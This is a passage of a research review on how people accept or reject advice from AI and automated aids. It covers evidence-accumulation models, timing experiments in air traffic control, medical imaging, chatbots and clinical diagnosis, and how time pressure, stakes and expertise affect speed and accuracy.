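Inhibition can't bring any total to its threshold. It only holds one answer back, so something else has to push the recommended answer forward, and in the model that push comes from the aircraft. The researchers therefore conclude that participants couldn't have relied on the aid alone and must have sampled the case before answering. Excitation, in contrast, could produce an answer without any information from the case. At 0.1 per second, this would take 8.3 seconds in the example, which is longer than the time limit. At 0.4, it would take 2.3 seconds.

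This conclusion depends partly on the accuracy scores. Someone who was merely impatient might build up support for both answers at the same rate without looking at the aircraft. Inhibition would then hold back the answer the aid opposed, so the recommended answer would usually win. The model would show only inhibition, even though that person was copying the aid. But that person would also accept nearly all the wrong advice. The participants rejected 73% of it, so they must have used what they saw of the aircraft on most trials.

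They could still have copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on the rest. They would have had to copy it about 18% of the time to lower accuracy with wrong advice from 89% to 73%. Accuracy with right advice would then be 91%, somewhat below the observed 94%. Copying also doesn't explain the slow rejections, because people who ignored the aid should have rejected wrong advice in about 2.02 seconds, not 2.48. Participants may still have weighed the advice on most trials and copied it on a few. The model estimates an average rate for each person in each condition, so it can't identify the trials on which someone skipped the check.

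*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes advice-taking in terms of signal detection theory, which separates a person's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the air traffic task, participants accepted 94% of right recommendations and 27% of wrong ones. By the standard formula, this is a bias of −0.47, where a negative number means a tendency to accept. That tendency could come from a head start for the recommended answer, added support for it or reduced support for the other answer, and the choices alone don't show which. The decision times favour reduced support for the other answer, because right advice didn't save any time. The researchers also tested a model in which the advice gave one answer a head start, and found no evidence for it.

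The reward scheme gave participants a good reason to look at the aircraft. In each aided block of 600 trials, they earned a point for every correct answer, lost one for rejecting right advice and nine for accepting wrong advice. Someone who always followed the aid would have been right 540 times and wrong 60 times, for a total of zero points. Participants didn't know the exact weights, but the instructions stated that accepting wrong advice would lose them many more points than rejecting right advice. The researchers point out that reviewers who face no such penalty may behave differently.

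### More reliable aids

In a follow-up, *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of air traffic task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. They asked when people treat an aid as an advisor and when its advice comes closer to triggering the response itself. In their model, an aid acts as an advisor if its advice only inhibits the opposing answer, while advice that excites the answer it recommends can drive the response directly.

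Participants built up evidence directly from the 95% aid's advice, but mostly used the 75% aid's advice without doing so. The more reliable aid also had larger effects on choices and times, and participants trusted it more. Those estimated to build up more evidence directly from the advice tended to report more trust. As in the first experiment, participants took longer when they correctly rejected wrong advice than on matched trials without an aid.

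These results suggest that how to interpret a fast acceptance depends on how good the aid is. If advice mainly inhibits the other answer, accepting it should take about as long as deciding alone, so unusually fast acceptances need another explanation. Acceptances should be faster if advice excites the recommended answer, even when the person still looks at the case. Excitation can be weak or strong, so finding some of it with the 95% aid doesn't show that people stopped checking.

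The 2026 guide by Strickland and colleagues similarly summarizes the air traffic work as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when the aid is more reliable than they are.

The guide also reanalyses an experiment in which participants sometimes had to watch for particular call signs while judging conflicts. With this extra task, the evidence for inhibition was strong and there was no sign of excitation. Without it, the evidence was less clear. The Bayes factor was almost exactly 1 for inhibition and 0.43 for excitation. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit the presence of an effect with how well they fit its absence, and a value of 1 favours neither. Yet the model fitted much worse when both effects were removed, so the advice clearly influenced the race, though it is uncertain precisely how.

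Thresholds were also lower with the aid than without it in that experiment, at least when participants didn't have to watch for call signs. In the 2021 experiment, they were slightly lower with the aid on the second day, though simulations suggested that this had little effect on performance. So there is some indication that people require less evidence when they have an aid, but in these experiments the advice affected them mainly through the accumulation rates.

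### Advice from an AI or from people

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) did find a threshold difference in a study of medical images, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. They showed people X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet along with advice that read "Fractured" or "Not fractured". Participants pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. They were members of the public recruited online, not clinicians, and the analysis included 46 of them in each of the two experiments.

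Each participant judged 196 images twice, once with advice attributed to an AI and once with advice attributed to people. The people were supposedly other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. In reality, the researchers had set each source's accuracy, at about 65% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Participants who took too long saw messages urging them to respond faster.

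People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. The researchers had expected them to be more hesitant about AI advice, and considered three ways in which this could happen in the model:

- The rate could be lower, if people gave AI advice less weight as evidence.
- The starting point could be less favourable to agreeing, if people distrusted AI advice from the outset.
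- The threshold could be higher for both answers, if people were more cautious in general.

They concluded that the effect came from the threshold. In the first experiment, the model that best balanced fit and simplicity used the same rates for human and AI advice. When the advice was right, the estimated distance to "agree" was 3.51 for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice, with a 99% probability that the AI value was higher. For the other three combinations of answer and correctness, that probability was between 82% and 94%.

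The second experiment is less convincing. The corresponding probabilities were 82%, 31%, 70% and 83%, where 50% would mean no sign of a difference either way. The best model also allowed the rates to differ between AI and human advice, although the average estimates for the two were almost the same. Van Maanen and colleagues regard this as a replication, but call the effects small and say they need further replication.

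They found a difference 5 to 30 times as large between the evidence people needed to agree and the evidence they needed to disagree. They interpret it as a prior preference for agreeing, which makes sense when advice is usually right. But their estimates show this preference mainly when the advice was wrong. For wrong human advice in the first experiment, the distance to "agree" was 2.58 and the distance to "disagree" was 4.43. For right human advice, the distances were nearly equal, at 3.51 and 3.68. In the second experiment, the distance to "disagree" was the shorter one when the advice was right.

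A preference that people hold before examining an image can't depend on whether the advice about that image is right. Strickland and colleagues likewise kept thresholds the same for conflicts and non-conflicts in their air traffic model, because people would have to know the answer already to set a different threshold for each. The X-ray models that kept the threshold the same for right and wrong advice fitted worse. So the decisions did differ in some way between right and wrong advice, but it is doubtful that a prior preference explains the difference.

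Caution also didn't clearly lead to better use of the advice. In the first experiment, people were slower with AI advice and the model estimated higher thresholds for them, yet the analysis of their choices found no effect of the advice's source on how often they agreed with it. In the second, they agreed slightly less often with AI advice when it correctly indicated no fracture (88%, compared with 92% for advice from radiologists). That would be slightly more underreliance, not less overreliance. A difference of 50 or 90 milliseconds would be undetectable in any single decision, and it emerged here only because the researchers had thousands of decisions.

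*A race to belief* (2025) modelled whether people preferred to consult an AI or a human. The rate at which evidence built up accounted for most of the difference, favouring the AI for questions of knowledge and the human for social questions. The estimated starting point was almost exactly midway in both examples. This doesn't contradict the X-ray results, because choosing whom to ask is different from accepting an answer, but it makes it harder to link people's attitude to AI to one particular parameter.

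### Where the models are hard to apply

The estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't fully test. Doubling the threshold, start point and rate in the opening example still gives a time of 2.3 seconds. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, usually by setting the variability of one rate to 1. This choice affects how they should interpret the other parameters, so a threshold of 3.5 in one study can't be compared with a threshold of 1.0 in another.

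The diffusion model, another accumulation model, has a single running total that moves toward one of two boundaries as the evidence favours one answer or the other. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of accumulation models in traffic research, explains that this total fluctuates at random, whereas evidence in the linear ballistic accumulator rises steadily. In a diffusion model, evidence for accepting is also evidence against rejecting, so excitation and inhibition aren't separate effects. The air traffic results would then need another explanation. Perhaps the advice pushed the total toward the recommended answer, and people moved their boundaries farther apart, which cancelled out the time saved. The claim that people sampled the case depends less on the choice of model, because the 73% accuracy also supports it.

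The effect of advice may also change with item difficulty. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with and without an aid. In one experiment, valid advice made their processing more efficient, especially on difficult items. This benefit was less apparent when the researchers mixed different kinds of aid at random. The opening example may therefore be too simple, because it added 0.1 to the rate in every case.

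The models also need a lot of data. Each participant in the first air traffic experiment saw wrong advice on only 120 of 2,400 trials and accepted it about 32 times, which leaves few errors for estimating how such errors arise. Collecting 2,400 decisions is practical at two seconds each, but it would take 200 hours per participant if each case took five minutes to read. For studies too small to fit the model, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern they associate with inhibition: right advice improves accuracy, wrong advice reduces it, and correct answers take longer when the advice is wrong. Even this requires knowing which advice was wrong and having comparable decisions made without an aid.

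Longer tasks also give people more ways to save time. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with up to 60 seconds for each choice. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and take hazards along the route into account. People whose aid was reliable on 90% of missions decided faster than those whose aid was reliable on 65%. In a fitted accumulator model, this difference might appear as a higher rate of accumulation. But a person could also have checked one hazard and ignored the others, or checked the aid's figures on only some missions, and a steadily rising total describes neither of these well.

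Evidence builds up even less steadily when someone reads a long document. A reader can go several minutes without learning anything relevant and then reach the line that decides the matter. In a conversation with an AI system, the person can also ask questions, and the answers change both the evidence and the options. The linear ballistic accumulator can handle more than two answers, but it still needs a fixed set of them and a clear moment when the decision begins, and there may be neither when someone gradually accepts a suggestion over ten messages.

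## Laboratory experiments that time people as they take AI advice

Few experiments on AI advice collect the thousands of decisions that an accumulation model needs, so most compare average times instead. In some, people set their own pace. If slow decisions are better or worse than quick ones, the extra time may be the cause, or harder cases may have affected both the time and the answer. In others, researchers randomly assign some people to hurry, so they can measure the effect of hurrying.

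### Taking longer and changing one's mind

Spillner and colleagues found that in the student task, disagreement with the AI and longer explanations slowed the second decision. When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%.

The explanations that took longest to read were also the most persuasive. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw a bar chart had 4.9 times the odds of switching and those who saw text had 6.5 times the odds, though the interval for text runs from 2 to 22. But text hardly helped people without experience of AI to choose when to switch. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were more selective, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time.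 The formats aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers added text and bar charts in a second round of the study, which used a different model to give the advice.

Spending longer on the advice, whatever its format, was associated with slightly more switching, but the estimate is compatible with no effect. The association was clearer for time spent on the first choice, with people who took longer being less likely to change it. The researchers suggest that these people had become attached to a choice they had thought about. They also suggest that a long first decision is a sign of doubt, but that is hard to reconcile with this result, because doubt should have made the slower people easier to persuade.

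Slow second decisions were less accurate than quick ones, but the extra time may not be the reason. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72.3% of all cases. The switching rates imply that they did so in only about 55% of disagreements with the AI, and that the AI was right in roughly 64% of disagreements. Disagreements took about twice as long, so the slow decisions must have included more of them, and would have been less accurate even if the extra time had no effect.

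Times in the same data also vary for no obvious reason. After the model adjusts for agreement, explanation format and first decision time, a participant who is one standard deviation slower than average takes about 1.5 times as long. The remaining variation within each person is larger, with one standard deviation doubling or halving the time. Someone who typically takes six seconds on a certain kind of case would take less than three or more than twelve on about a third of such cases, so a single three-second acceptance from that person would not be unusual.

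Some of the extra time may not be spent weighing advice. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, participants took longer with an X-ray view of their surroundings than with a small map. The researchers measured how long each person spent on the initial search and subtracted it. After that, participants took about the same time with either display when they had no AI advice. The adjusted time is closer to decision time than the raw figure, though the researchers acknowledge that it is still an imperfect measure.

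### Higher stakes and longer decisions

If slow decisions are careful ones, people with a reason to take care should decide more slowly and be harder to mislead. Johnson tested this with his images of invented creatures. He told a low-stakes group that the disease was mild and that they would lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told a raised-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 images.

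The raised-stakes group took longer to make diagnoses with the AI's help, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. Johnson assigned the 52 participants at random, so these results are evidence that the higher stakes caused both the longer times and the overreliance, although the groups were small. The experiment provides no evidence that taking longer caused the overreliance. It is also unclear how differently the two groups felt about the task, since both gave its importance a median rating of 5 out of 5.

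Johnson then modelled how time related to reliance, using only images on which the participant's unaided answer had differed from the AI's. He fitted the same equation to two outcomes:

log-odds of a correct response = a + b × time + c × stakes + d × (time × stakes) + person + image

Correct reliance on the AI means adopting its answer when one's own was wrong, and correct self-reliance means keeping one's own answer when the AI's was wrong. Time is measured in standard deviations, and the stakes variable is 0 for the low-stakes group and 1 for the raised-stakes group, so b is the effect of time under low stakes and b + d is its effect under raised stakes.

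Under low stakes, one more standard deviation of time multiplied the odds of correct self-reliance by 3.09. Under raised stakes, it multiplied them by 3.09 × 0.32, or 0.99. The multipliers for correct reliance on the AI were 0.58 under low stakes and 0.84 under raised stakes. Suppose that low-stakes participants who take an average time respond correctly at the group's median rates, which were 61% when the AI was right and 42% when it was wrong. The estimates then imply the following percentages:

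| | Average time | One standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes: adopts right advice | 61% | 48% |
| Low stakes: rejects wrong advice | 42% | 69% |
| Raised stakes: adopts right advice | 68% | 64% |
| Raised stakes: rejects wrong advice | 26% | 26% |

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. They rejected wrong advice more often, which on its own would suggest careful checking, but they were also worse at recognising correct advice. Careful checking should help with both, so their slowness looks more like resistance to the AI than care.

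When the stakes were raised, slower decisions were no longer associated with rejecting wrong advice. The multiplier of 0.99 means that participants were about equally likely to follow wrong advice whether they decided slowly or quickly. It doesn't support the claim in Johnson's abstract that participants deferred to wrong advice more as their decision time increased.

These multipliers describe correlations. The model gives each person their own baseline rate of reliance, but it doesn't separate people who are slow in general from decisions that were slow for the person making them. It also treats each first-round answer as what the participant would have said in the second round without advice. Someone guessing on a difficult image might have changed their answer anyway, and with two possible diagnoses, any change counts as a move to the AI's answer.

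### Speeding up over a long session

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, studied whether people speed up during an experiment because of practice or complacency. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. The AI was wrong once in every block of five biographies. They randomized the order of the blocks and of the biographies within each block, so later biographies were no easier on average.

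Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting without explanations, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10, and the share who accepted the AI's wrong predictions rose from 47% to 60%. Their overall agreement with the AI also rose, from about 72% to 82%, so they must have accepted more of its right predictions too, roughly 78% at the start and 87% by the end. The rise in accepted errors is therefore not clear evidence of growing complacency.

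In signal detection terms, participants became more willing to accept advice, but their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones barely changed (sensitivity was about 0.9 at the start and the end). By the end they reached that sensitivity in less than half the time, which suggests that practice helped. Their greater willingness to accept advice could be complacency or reasonable trust in an AI that was right 80% of the time. These are rough calculations from separately fitted lines, with about a dozen people in each of the study's four groups.

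To keep other participants fresh, Zhang and colleagues gave them five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. These participants sped up even more. Those who saw no explanations went from about 51 seconds to 26, yet their acceptance of wrong predictions fell slightly, from about 56% to 51%. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose in the corresponding group that saw explanations.

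The researchers warn against reading much into this difference because the sample was small. The breaks also may not have worked as planned, since participants complained about the number of sessions and many may have been straining to read on phones. The comparison therefore didn't show whether long experiments cause overreliance. It is still a reason to record each decision's position in the session, since accepting advice in ten seconds would have been quick for the first biography but ordinary for the last.

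### Working against a countdown

In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. They randomly assigned what kind of help each person got and whether that person saw a countdown, which was used to hurry some of them. The "mixed" group received no advice, concurrent advice or advice after judgment, chosen at random for each puzzle. The scores below give half credit for a medicine that works but isn't the best.

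| Help | Time, no countdown | Time, countdown | Score, no countdown | Score, countdown | Overreliance, no countdown | Overreliance, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s | 44 s | 66% | 51% | n/a | n/a |
| Concurrent advice | 76 s | 41 s | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after judgment | 79 s | 55 s | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 76 s | 54 s | 73% | 73% | 50% | 44% |

With concurrent advice, the countdown nearly halved decision time and raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. This is much better evidence that haste increases overreliance than a correlation between the two would be, because participants didn't choose to hurry. The first experiment found a smaller rise, from 51% to 56%, which could have been due to chance, but habits carried over from the timed blocks probably made that comparison less clear.

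The hurried participants may not have been making a mistake, though. Their score fell by only three points, and at those speeds they could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16, earning roughly 22 points instead of 12. People with no aid lost 15 points of accuracy under the countdown, so the AI's advice helped more when people were in a hurry. Overreliance here also includes accepting a second-best medicine, which might be sensible when other sick aliens are waiting for treatment.

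Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, and then reconsidered. The experiments shortened either the time for the first answer or the time for reconsidering it. Cutting the first period didn't consistently increase reliance, and cutting the second usually reduced it. This makes sense if people in a hurry take whichever answer needs less work. When the advice appears alongside the question, that is often the AI's answer, but once people have an answer of their own, it may be quicker to keep it.

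But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found more reliance under time pressure even with a measure that depends on a person's own estimate. The measure, called the weight of advice, is how far someone moves from that estimate toward the AI's. Among 28 participants, its average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The formula is undefined when the person and the AI agree from the start, so the researchers left those cases out.

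Some people relied on the aliens' AI doctor much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate, and found that someone's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the second ten. Under time pressure, the overreliers in the mixed condition scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after they had made their own judgment, which took longer. On easy puzzles they scored about the same either way. The other group gained little from the slower procedure on either easy or hard puzzles.

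The finding that overreliers do badly is partly circular, because people were put in that group for accepting wrong advice. The researchers reduced this problem by also classifying people on the first half of the session and scoring them on the second. The overreliers still did not beat both the AI alone and people without an aid, while the others mostly did. The comparison of procedures on hard puzzles is exploratory, but each person got a random mix of the procedures, so it is fair evidence that slowing the overreliers down helped.

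Swaroop and colleagues report that overreliers were quicker on average, but the printed statistics can't be right. The paper gives correlations of −0.04 with the countdown (p = 0.0008) and −0.02 without it (p < 0.0001). With 138 people, a correlation of −0.04 would have a p-value of about 0.6, and a p-value of 0.0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28. Perhaps the printed numbers are regression slopes. Either way, they don't show how well speed identifies an overrelier.

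### Working against a queue

Many workers hurry because people are waiting, so a countdown is an artificial source of pressure. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied the pressure of people waiting, using simulated customers who each wanted a joke. Participants saw a customer's ratings of four jokes, then recommended one of eight others. A button revealed and selected an algorithm's recommendation, so participants could accept it in two clicks.

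Snyder and colleagues varied the quality of the algorithm and how often customers arrived. In the heavy-load condition, a new customer came every eight seconds on average. A participant who spent 12 seconds on each customer would serve 25 in a five-minute round, while about 37 arrived. Participants earned more for jokes the customers liked and for serving them promptly, and nothing for customers still in line when the round ended. They therefore had good reason to click the button and move on.

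People used the algorithm more when the queue was heavy and when the algorithm was better. But they worked faster than people without an algorithm only when both were true, even though speeding up would have earned them more in every condition. *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, reports a sample of roughly 400 people and describes them as averse to using recommendations to make fast decisions.

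This separates how often people follow advice from how soon they follow it, which a log of fast acceptances combines. A worker who follows nearly every recommendation after a long pause is relying heavily on the aid, but a rule that flags quick acceptances would miss her. She might be checking the advice during the pause, or she might be reluctant to let the algorithm decide and then let it decide anyway. The air traffic participants also saved no time by accepting correct advice, but their accuracy scores helped to show that they were using the information in the case.

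Algorithm users with a heavy queue and the better algorithm served customers faster than algorithm users in the other conditions. They became especially quick in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's advice. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) explain in an earlier working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, that more customers also mean more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. The screen showed what the last customer had paid. Random assignment shows that the heavier load increased reliance, but part of that effect may come from learning that the algorithm was good rather than from hurrying.

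### Timing a chatbot's answer

With a chatbot, the person has to ask for the advice before taking it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) divides the time on a task into three parts:

total time = writing the prompt + waiting for the answer + reading and processing the answer

Any checking of the answer would normally happen in the last part, which also includes time spent just reading. The paper reports that much of the effort of using the AI went into writing the prompt, so a short total could come from a short question, and a long one from someone who struggled to phrase the question and then copied the reply. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) timed people from when they saw a factual question to when they clicked "next". That interval includes any time they spent opening the chatbot's sources, which is a useful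 kind of checking, but also the time they spent reading the question.

When answers appear word by word, the measured decision time can leave out time spent reading. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured response time from when the whole explanation had appeared, or the prediction if there was no explanation, so someone who read along could spend a long time on the text and still record a short response time. Participants took much longer with the most aggressively persuasive explanations, but their times varied widely, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. People also relied on the AI more with some types than with others, without a corresponding difference in accuracy, and longer responses weren't better, as with the text explanations in the student task.

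In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report the largest of these experiments with assigned time pressure. They gave 485 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and let them consult a chatbot on most of them. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and a confident wrong one on others. They randomly assigned 228 participants a limit of 30 seconds per question and gave the rest no time limit.

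| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its answer when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The thirty-second limit clearly made the questions harder, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as they did without a limit. They followed right answers less often, which closed the gap between the two rates, though this change in selectivity wasn't statistically reliable. Some may have run out of time, since they had to read the question, type it, read the reply and enter an answer within the limit. Perhaps overreliance also couldn't increase much, because people with unlimited time already accepted three wrong answers in four.

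Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of their three experiments is less reassuring. When people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time overall, but only 6.2% of the time under the time limit. In another 13.8% of cases under the limit, they rejected its answer but still got the question wrong, which leaves 80% in which they accepted it. That 80% doesn't match the 72.3% in the table, possibly because the two analyses treat unanswered questions differently. On either figure, the limit most clearly made successful corrections rarer, and people who rejected a wrong answer had little time left to work out a better one.

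In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong chatbot answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). In Johnson's experiment, by contrast, higher stakes increased overreliance. One difference is that his participants got no such feedback during the main task, so they had a reason to try harder but no way to learn when the AI was wrong. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

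How people spend their time may be more informative than how long they take. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants with low overreliance reviewed a chatbot's answer before acting on it, then edited specific parts of their work. Those with high overreliance kept going back to the chatbot and pasted in long passages. In a quiz, they also tended to sit idle on the task page and then write and rewrite their prompts. Timing them from the start of the question would count this as time on the task and might make them look thoughtful. These findings are again correlations, because participants chose how to work.

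A slow chatbot seems to make people slightly less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answer took twice as long as similar answers from the same model, visitors were a little over one percentage point less likely to ask a second question. Because some questions might both slow the model down and end conversations, the study also estimated the effect using the delays that other visitors to the same models met on the same day. This estimate was about the same, though less precise. A follow-up question isn't necessarily a check, but it is one of the few ways to test an answer without leaving the conversation.

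## Timing studies of clinicians

Most people in these experiments were new to the task. Doctors have years of practice, some more than others, and their speed partly reflects that practice even when they get no advice.

### Experts and novices

*Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns* (Cortese, Hruska and colleagues, 2026) compared ten practising gastroenterologists with ten second-year medical students. Each person worked through 16 written cases in a brain scanner, with 80 seconds to read each one and then up to 20 seconds to pick one of four diagnoses. The gastroenterologists took 5.5 seconds on average to pick and were right 77% of the time, while the students took 8.2 seconds and were right 62% of the time.

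If these answers were pooled without regard to who gave them, the fast ones would probably be more accurate, even if speed made no difference to anybody's accuracy. Suppose that three-quarters of the gastroenterologists' answers and a quarter of the students' count as fast, and that within each group fast and slow answers are equally accurate. The fast answers would then be right 73% of the time and the slow ones 66%, only because more of the fast ones came from gastroenterologists.

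People were also more accurate on easy cases (77%) than on hard ones (61%), in which the patient information conflicted with the analytical data. Cortese and colleagues write in their discussion that people were slower on hard cases too, but they don't report difficulty among the significant effects on time. This may be because people had already had 80 seconds to read the case when the options appeared, so much of the extra work on a hard case would have gone unrecorded.

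Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, found a similar gap in a larger study that timed the whole case. Forty-six emergency physicians took 54 seconds per case and got 71% right, while 152 residents (doctors still training in a specialty) took 65 seconds and got 43% right.

But experienced doctors aren't always faster. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, reading a mammogram without AI took consultants 81 seconds, junior residents 70 and senior residents 58. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), three readers with one year of experience had median times of 2.1 to 3.0 seconds per case without AI, while three with 14 to 36 years had medians of 3.6 to 9.

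### Quick diagnoses and correct ones

Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, asked 75 Canadian medical graduates to diagnose 25 written cases just after sitting a licensing exam. Faster responses were more accurate, with an overall correlation of −0.54 between response time and accuracy. The relationship held individually for 23 of the 25 cases, so quicker responses to easy cases can't fully explain it. It also held after the researchers adjusted for exam scores.

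Exam scores measure general knowledge, though, and on 19 of the cases graduates with more experience of that diagnosis were more accurate. Someone who has seen three patients with gout will probably recognise the fourth quickly and correctly, whatever their exam score.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, had 117 internal medicine residents diagnose eight cases each, then compared the time each resident took on correct and wrong diagnoses. After adjusting for case length, they found that correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129. Because the comparison was within residents, the difference wasn't merely due to better doctors being faster.

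The difference is too small to be much help in judging any one diagnosis. The effect size was 0.37, which implies that one resident's average time for wrong diagnoses would exceed another resident's average for correct ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Times for single diagnoses must overlap even more than these averages do.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to read different cases beforehand, but they didn't randomize how long residents took, so the relationship between time and accuracy is a correlation here too. They hoped that residents would wrongly reuse a diagnosis from the earlier cases on a similar-looking patient. This mostly failed, since residents who had seen the diagnosis didn't give it significantly more often than those who hadn't.

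Staal and colleagues looked at the four cases in which the planted diagnosis turned up somewhat more often. Residents who wrongly gave it took 115 seconds, the same as those who were correct, while residents who made other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents wrongly gave the planted diagnosis, so the difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the difference is real, it matters for advice, because a recommendation also supplies a ready-made answer. Doctors who wrongly accept a recommendation might take no longer than doctors who are correct, and the slow errors would come from doctors who could not think of a good answer.

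Sherbino's case-by-case analysis compares different people on the same case, while Staal's compares the same people on different cases. Neither rules out the possibility that a doctor knows some diseases much better than others, and is both fast and correct on the familiar ones. The residents did rate the cases they got right as less complex. *Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a commentary on this research, similarly suggests that the important factor is how typical the patient's symptoms are of the disease. Some researchers have therefore tried changing how fast doctors work.

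### Telling doctors to hurry or slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, told one group of residents to be as quick as they could without making mistakes, and another to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. With about a hundred residents per group diagnosing 20 cases each, the margin of error on that half-point difference is roughly three or four points, so slowing down might have helped a little, but probably not by ten points.

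Within each group, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than correct ones, but making people slower didn't make their answers worse. This is what one would expect if difficulty causes both the delay and the error.

The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, since one group came from 2010 and the other from 2011. The 2010 group may also include many of Sherbino's graduates, who sat the same exam that year. Monteiro and colleagues did randomize and got the same result. Their hurried participants took 55 seconds per case and the others took 73, but hurrying didn't affect accuracy. Interruptions added about eight seconds and didn't affect accuracy either.

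*Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, allowed one group 15 minutes for its cases and another group 30. The second group spent only 31% more time per case (68 seconds compared with 52) and made slightly more errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other trials found that physicians did worse when hurried. Mason, Locke and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, review one in which researchers made some of 42 physicians feel that they were falling behind. Those physicians worked faster but less accurately. In another, 25 physicians watched recorded consultations and then filled in a form. They did worse when they had less time for the form.

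The studies may conflict partly because of how the researchers hurried people. A doctor who hears that she is behind schedule may worry, which could hurt her accuracy apart from any loss of thinking time. Doctors with less time to fill in a form may write less without reasoning any worse. But Norman's hurried group was still told not to make mistakes, and more than a minute per case is enough for a good deal of analysis. Mason and colleagues also point out that only a few research groups do this work. Largely the same Canadian team ran the studies by Sherbino, Norman and Monteiro.

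It is still surprising that a 20-second difference didn't lower accuracy, when a countdown clearly made people without an aid do worse on the alien puzzles. The countdown shortened their times much more, but the tasks also differ in how much extra time can help. The puzzle rules were on the screen, so anyone with enough time could work out the answer. A resident who has never learned about a disease can't recognise it by looking at the case for another 20 seconds. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) attributes diagnostic errors to lack of access to the right knowledge, not to thinking too fast or too slowly. Residents who get 45% of cases right presumably lack a lot of that knowledge.

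Checking advice is sometimes more like solving the puzzles. A doctor can find out that a patient is allergic to a recommended drug by reading the record, but she may not read it if she is short of time. These trials are therefore weak evidence that doctors can safely hurry when reviewing recommendations.

A more specific instruction than "slow down" might work better. Mason and colleagues describe an experiment with 36 residents in which earlier cases misled the second-years into misdiagnosing similar ones. The residents diagnosed more cases correctly when they went back over them in a structured way. In contrast, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a randomized trial in which general advice to slow down didn't help trainees or faculty with cases designed to mislead them.

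Reflection doesn't always improve diagnostic accuracy. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* asked some students for six alternative diagnoses. They came up with three on average and had no more time in total than students with a shorter exercise, so the comparison is a weak test of additional reflection.

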